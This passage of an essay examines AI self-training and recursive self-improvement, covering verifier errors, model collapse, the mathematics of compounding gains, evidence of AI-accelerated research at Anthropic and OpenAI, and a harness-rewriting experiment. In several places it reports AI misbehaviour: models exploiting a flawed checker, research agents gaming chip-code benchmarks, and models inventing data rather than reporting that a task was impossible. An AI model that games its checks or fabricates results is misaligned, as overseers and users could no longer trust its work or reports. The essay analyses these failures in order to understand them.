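Right answers take over if J is positive, with a smaller J only slowing the process, but wrong answers take over if J is negative. The paper's experiments with a small model learning to program showed the same change in outcome when J crossed zero.

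The filter that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones doubles the odds of a right answer each round. If the filter's errors are random, a generator that starts at 20% accuracy would rise to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% over five rounds.

Now suppose the filter always accepts one particular wrong answer, which makes up 1% of the generator's output at first. The ratio of that answer to the right one grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per round, so the wrong answer overtakes the right one in the 14th round. This would be hard to predict from average error rates measured at the start.

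Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the studies they reviewed: whether a model can find and repeatedly trigger a checker's error matters more than how often the checker makes it. In one study, a checker for arithmetic problems also rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. A perfect checker at every tenth training step helped with a milder flaw, but preventing collapse took one at every second step. Another study flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards.

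A small amount of outside checking can work well when the checker's errors are hard to exploit. In one study in the review, a majority answer earned a reward only if it also passed a check based on a Lean proof. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this did about as well as training with true labels (35.4% compared with 35.6% for one of the models). In another study, 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based checker approved were right. Using its verdicts to weight the votes still improved training, but discarding every answer it rejected made training worse.

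#### Where a biased check leads

A fixed verifier can also limit how much a model improves through repeated training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that repeatedly training a model on filtered data pulls it towards the values the verifier favours. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier favours 9, and each round halves the model's distance from 9. A model that starts at 6 moves to 7.5, then 8.25, and keeps improving until it settles at 9. A model that starts at 10.5 gets closer to the truth in the first round, at 9.75, but then moves to 9.38 and also settles at 9, where its error is twice what it was at the start.

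In their experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator trained on only 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output. It reached 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The gains came from the filter, which had learned from those 60,000 images and passed on some of what they contained. With filters trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

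Checkers may also become less reliable as models improve. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Gains can shrink even when the checker costs nothing to run. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on its own verified programs. On the easier tasks, the most it could achieve rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points, and progress slowed in all four independent runs.

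## Whether improvement can compound without limit

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes a system better at producing the next improvement. For example, a model might discover a more efficient way to train models. Developers could use it to train a more capable successor, which might then discover an even better method. The model in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* became better at writing programs, but its training procedure stayed as the researchers had written it.

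People use "self-improvement" for three different claims. The weakest is that a system can improve itself, which self-training has already shown. A stronger claim is that each improvement makes the next one easier, and the strongest is that the process has no limit. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey study improvement against a fixed outside standard, so most of the literature tests only the weakest claim.

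### How gains add up

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to an ability, on a scale with no maximum. If each later gain is half the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20. If each gain is q times the last and q is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − q). If q is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Each gain compared with the last | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
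|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 times | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 times | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

A few rounds of noisy measurements may not distinguish a ratio of 0.9 between successive gains from one of 1.1. Shrinking gains don't prove there is a limit, because the ratio can change. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total passes 50 in the 83rd round and 100 in the 12,367th, and it has no upper limit.

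The ratio depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose an improvement makes research 20% more productive, but the next point of progress takes 30% more work. The ratio is then 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92, and the total approaches 130. If the next point takes only 10% more work, the ratio is about 1.09 and the total grows without limit.

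In the programming experiment, the second gain was 0.26 times the first on the easier tasks and 0.55 times on the harder ones. If each later gain had shrunk by the same ratio, the total gain would have approached about 10 points on the easier tasks and 11 on the harder ones.

The pace of improvement also depends on how long each round takes. If every round adds 10 points but takes twice as long as the last, progress per year keeps slowing even though the total has no limit.

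### The case for compounding

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces the idea of compounding improvement to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself. He suggested that those machines could do the same, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion.

The argument that AI improvement can compound without limit depends on several premises. AI systems must be able to do much of the work of AI research, and their improvements must help with further research, not just with other tasks. Each gain must outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one. The system must also be able to tell which of its changes are improvements.

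Anthropic, which develops Claude, presents evidence for the first premise in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures don't apply to real training runs.

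Productivity is harder to measure. In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to help as much as having every employee work four times as fast, since they would have to do everything faster, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

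There is also evidence that AI helps with further AI development. A video for prospective investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, describes how a Claude model got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days. Similar work used to take dozens of engineers months.

#### Why compounding needs error detection

Suppose a system tries 100 changes to itself. Ten would each add 1 point to its ability, and the other 90 would each subtract half a point. If its verifier accepts 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the harmful ones, the system gains 8 points and loses 2.25, for a net gain of 5.75.

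As the easy improvements run out, helpful changes become rarer. If only five of the 100 changes help, the same verifier produces a net gain of 1.6 points, and if only two help, a net loss of 0.85 points. A verifier that was good enough at the start can therefore make the system worse later, even if its error rates never change.

Anthropic's essay includes some evidence on how well Claude judges research. The company took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only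 about 20% of the time. A model that took over every decision would therefore fix some bad choices and spoil some good ones, as happens when a model revises its own answers.

Models do better when people define success in advance. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

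### Arguments for a limit

Several theoretical arguments suggest that self-improvement must eventually stop. Most of them concern systems that receive little or no outside input, so they may not apply to an AI that can run code and experiments.

Schaul's position paper on learning in a closed system, as described by Chen and colleagues, argues that an agent could master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. These conditions would be enough for success, so the argument doesn't prove that a closed system must stall. It is more useful as a list of ways such a system can fail.

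For some goals, running code can provide the feedback that self-improvement requires. A timer can show that a program became faster, but not that speed was the right thing to improve. An agent that writes its own tasks can broaden its experience, though it may keep writing similar ones. A single model's capacity is fixed, but a system with enough computing power could train a larger model.

Chen and colleagues also summarise a 2026 argument by Zenil that language models can't improve without limit through self-training unless they keep receiving outside information or gain a way to construct symbolic models, such as explicit programs or equations. The key assumption is that the supply of outside information fades away. If a system receives 1,000 useful outside results in the first round and half as many in each round as in the one before, it will never receive more than 2,000 in total. If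 it receives 100 every round, the total has no limit.

A system can keep getting new signal from experiments only if it can't already predict their results. A loop that reuses one fixed set of tests could therefore stop getting new signal, even though it runs code every day. Zenil's other exception might also apply, since current agents can write and test programs that model how something works.

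Another argument comes from computability theory, which studies what programs could compute with unlimited time and memory. Chen and colleagues say this theory proves that a system can't leave its current "computational layer" by modifying itself internally a finite number of times. To leave it, the system would need something like an external oracle, a source of answers that no program at the system's level could compute.

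Running code doesn't get around this theorem, because ordinary code isn't an oracle. But the limit is too high to matter much in practice. A program that plays chess badly and one that plays it perfectly are both ordinary programs, so they are in the same layer. An AI could become far better than people at research without leaving that layer.

#### Does a system have to understand itself?

Zhang and colleagues begin their argument with John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below some critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. A self-reproducing machine would need a working part and a description of itself to copy.

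Zhang and colleagues suggest that sustained self-improvement has a similar threshold. To cross it, a system must be able to simulate its own operation and use an adequate description of itself to choose changes. They prove that such programs can exist but conclude that current language models have only partial forms of this ability.

They present the threshold as a hypothesis, and it applies most naturally to a system that makes all its own improvements from the inside. Human researchers have improved language models for years by making a change, training a model and measuring the result, without being able to predict the effects in detail. An agent with access to the training code can do the same.

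Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. This doesn't rule out progress, because a system can reject any change it can't evaluate. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Practical systems use tests instead, so they are much easier to build but can accept harmful changes.

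### A research agent that improves its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published in September 2026 by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI, reports an experiment with AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an agent that does AI research. The harness is the code around a language model that controls its prompts, its memory and how it searches for solutions. The language models did not change.

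The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets a fixed budget to improve programs for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. It sees one set of scores while it works, but its grade comes from separate, hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps the new version only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

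The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven set new records, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs also produced improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites.

Keeping the highest of many noisy scores can make progress look larger than it is. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. But an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final agent on two of them.

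Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The new agent tried several strategies instead of always building on its best solution so far. It replaced its full history with short summaries, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter, and repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. Another change, a rule for ignoring lucky scores, never affected which solution the agent chose.

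The agents also cheated less in a separate test of code for AI chips, where a program could score well when tested alone but give little benefit in real training. This problem fell from 55% of cases to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. The difference between 32% and 39% could easily be chance, since it is 12 cases against 15 out of only 38.

This is good evidence that an automated loop can improve a research agent. It is much weaker evidence for compounding, because the human-designed agent wrote every rewrite in the main run, and the improved agents served only as starting points for later rewrites. New records also didn't become more frequent, coming at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

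The researchers tested compounding separately by letting the step-47 agent run the outer loop. They compared it with the human-designed agent in three 50-step runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to reach its final level sooner, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and more runs would have been very expensive. People also chose the tasks, budgets and grading rule, so the system did not determine what counted as better research.

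### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI might also speed up research by helping a whole company. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration was due to AI.

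METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

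*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast, so AI would be multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.6. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

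Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

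In August, Anthropic said publicly that its research had become much faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This wording hid how close its estimate was to a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report.

A doubling of speed would be a large effect, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. If AI has given it a one-off boost, it will keep gaining 20 a year. If the gains compound, it might gain 40 next year and 80 the year after. Comparing only two periods can't distinguish these cases. Also, the index measures the combined work of Anthropic's staff, models and computers, and people were still choosing the research directions.

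### A sharp fall in prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should use this measure to track progress and set shared safety standards.

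overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

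Loss is a useful measure because the text supplies the correct answer for every token. A model can't lower its loss on new text by being consistent with its own answers. An AI system looking for better pretraining methods would therefore have a reliable outside check on every experiment, without needing people to grade the results.

But the loss figures don't show what caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, until a model from around March 2026 combined two years of human research. If so, the company could then make further rapid progress by using computing power that had been available all along, and loss would fall suddenly even if AI had contributed little. The fall would slow once OpenAI had caught up.

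Broader measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while most difficult tasks need a long chain of them. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A model could therefore become much better at research without a large fall in loss, or its loss could fall a lot without much improvement in research.

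OpenAI's researchers use AI far more than they did. A chart described by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This measures how much they used AI, but not how much it sped up their research. Pachocki's post forecasts that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

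### Compute and slow experiments

Even an AI that does research very quickly has to wait for the slowest part of the process. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

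The time training takes also limits how much AI can speed up progress. Suppose researchers spend one month planning a model and three months training it. If AI cuts the planning time to zero, each cycle still takes three months instead of four, so progress is only a third faster. AI can also help by making training more efficient or learning more from small experiments. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, so someone eventually has to test them at full scale.

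How much this matters depends on whether more research labour can make up for limited compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits what extra labour can achieve. The table shows how much research output rises in a standard economic model when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

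| Increase in research labour | Output if elasticity is 2 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 2.00 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chen and colleagues report that the study's two methods gave opposite answers. In the basic version, compute and labour were substitutes, so software research alone could keep accelerating. In the version that accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs, they were complements, so limited compute would hold progress back.

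The second version seems more realistic for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale, and the first for ideas they can test with little compute. The data cover only four companies and end before AI was doing much of their research, so they don't show which kind of idea will matter more.

A company can also get more out of the compute it has. In the investor video that Willison transcribed, Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", methods that produce the same model with less compute. With a 4-times multiplier, a model that used to take 100 units of compute to train takes 25. Two such multipliers would give a 16-fold improvement if their effects were independent, but less if both removed the same inefficiency. Anthropic expects Claude to discover multipliers by itself, at an increasing rate. That would ease the shortage of compute, although the experiments needed to find each multiplier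 also use compute.

Finite energy and materials would eventually limit even a self-improvement loop that kept finding better software. The more practical question is how far AI could improve before those limits slowed it down.

### Choosing what to work on

Research gets harder as people solve the easier problems, and part of the difficulty is choosing what to work on next. According to Anthropic's essay, people still have an advantage over AI in this area, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

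Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress even without this ability. Most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions while AI did the rest. This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but people would still choose the directions, so the speed of their decisions would limit how far the gains could compound.

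The essay also suggests that research judgment may be just another skill that models will learn. Learning it would require some way to tell good judgment from bad. Chen and colleagues divide the problem into checking whether a research direction worked and deciding which directions are worth testing. Better verifiers help with the checking, but they can't identify an important question that nobody has thought to ask.

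Even the first part is difficult when the product is a research paper. In one study covered by Chen and colleagues' survey, automated reviewers who saw only the papers rated the best agent's work about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. The work looked worse when reviewers also examined the code and results. In another study, seven leading models were given tasks where the necessary data were missing. All seven invented data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. A model trained on such papers in a loop could learn to write convincing reports instead of making real discoveries.

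Experience would help a model learn which directions are worth pursuing, but some of the most useful results come slowly. A company that tests its biggest ideas one at a time, in training runs that last three months, gets only four results a year to learn from.
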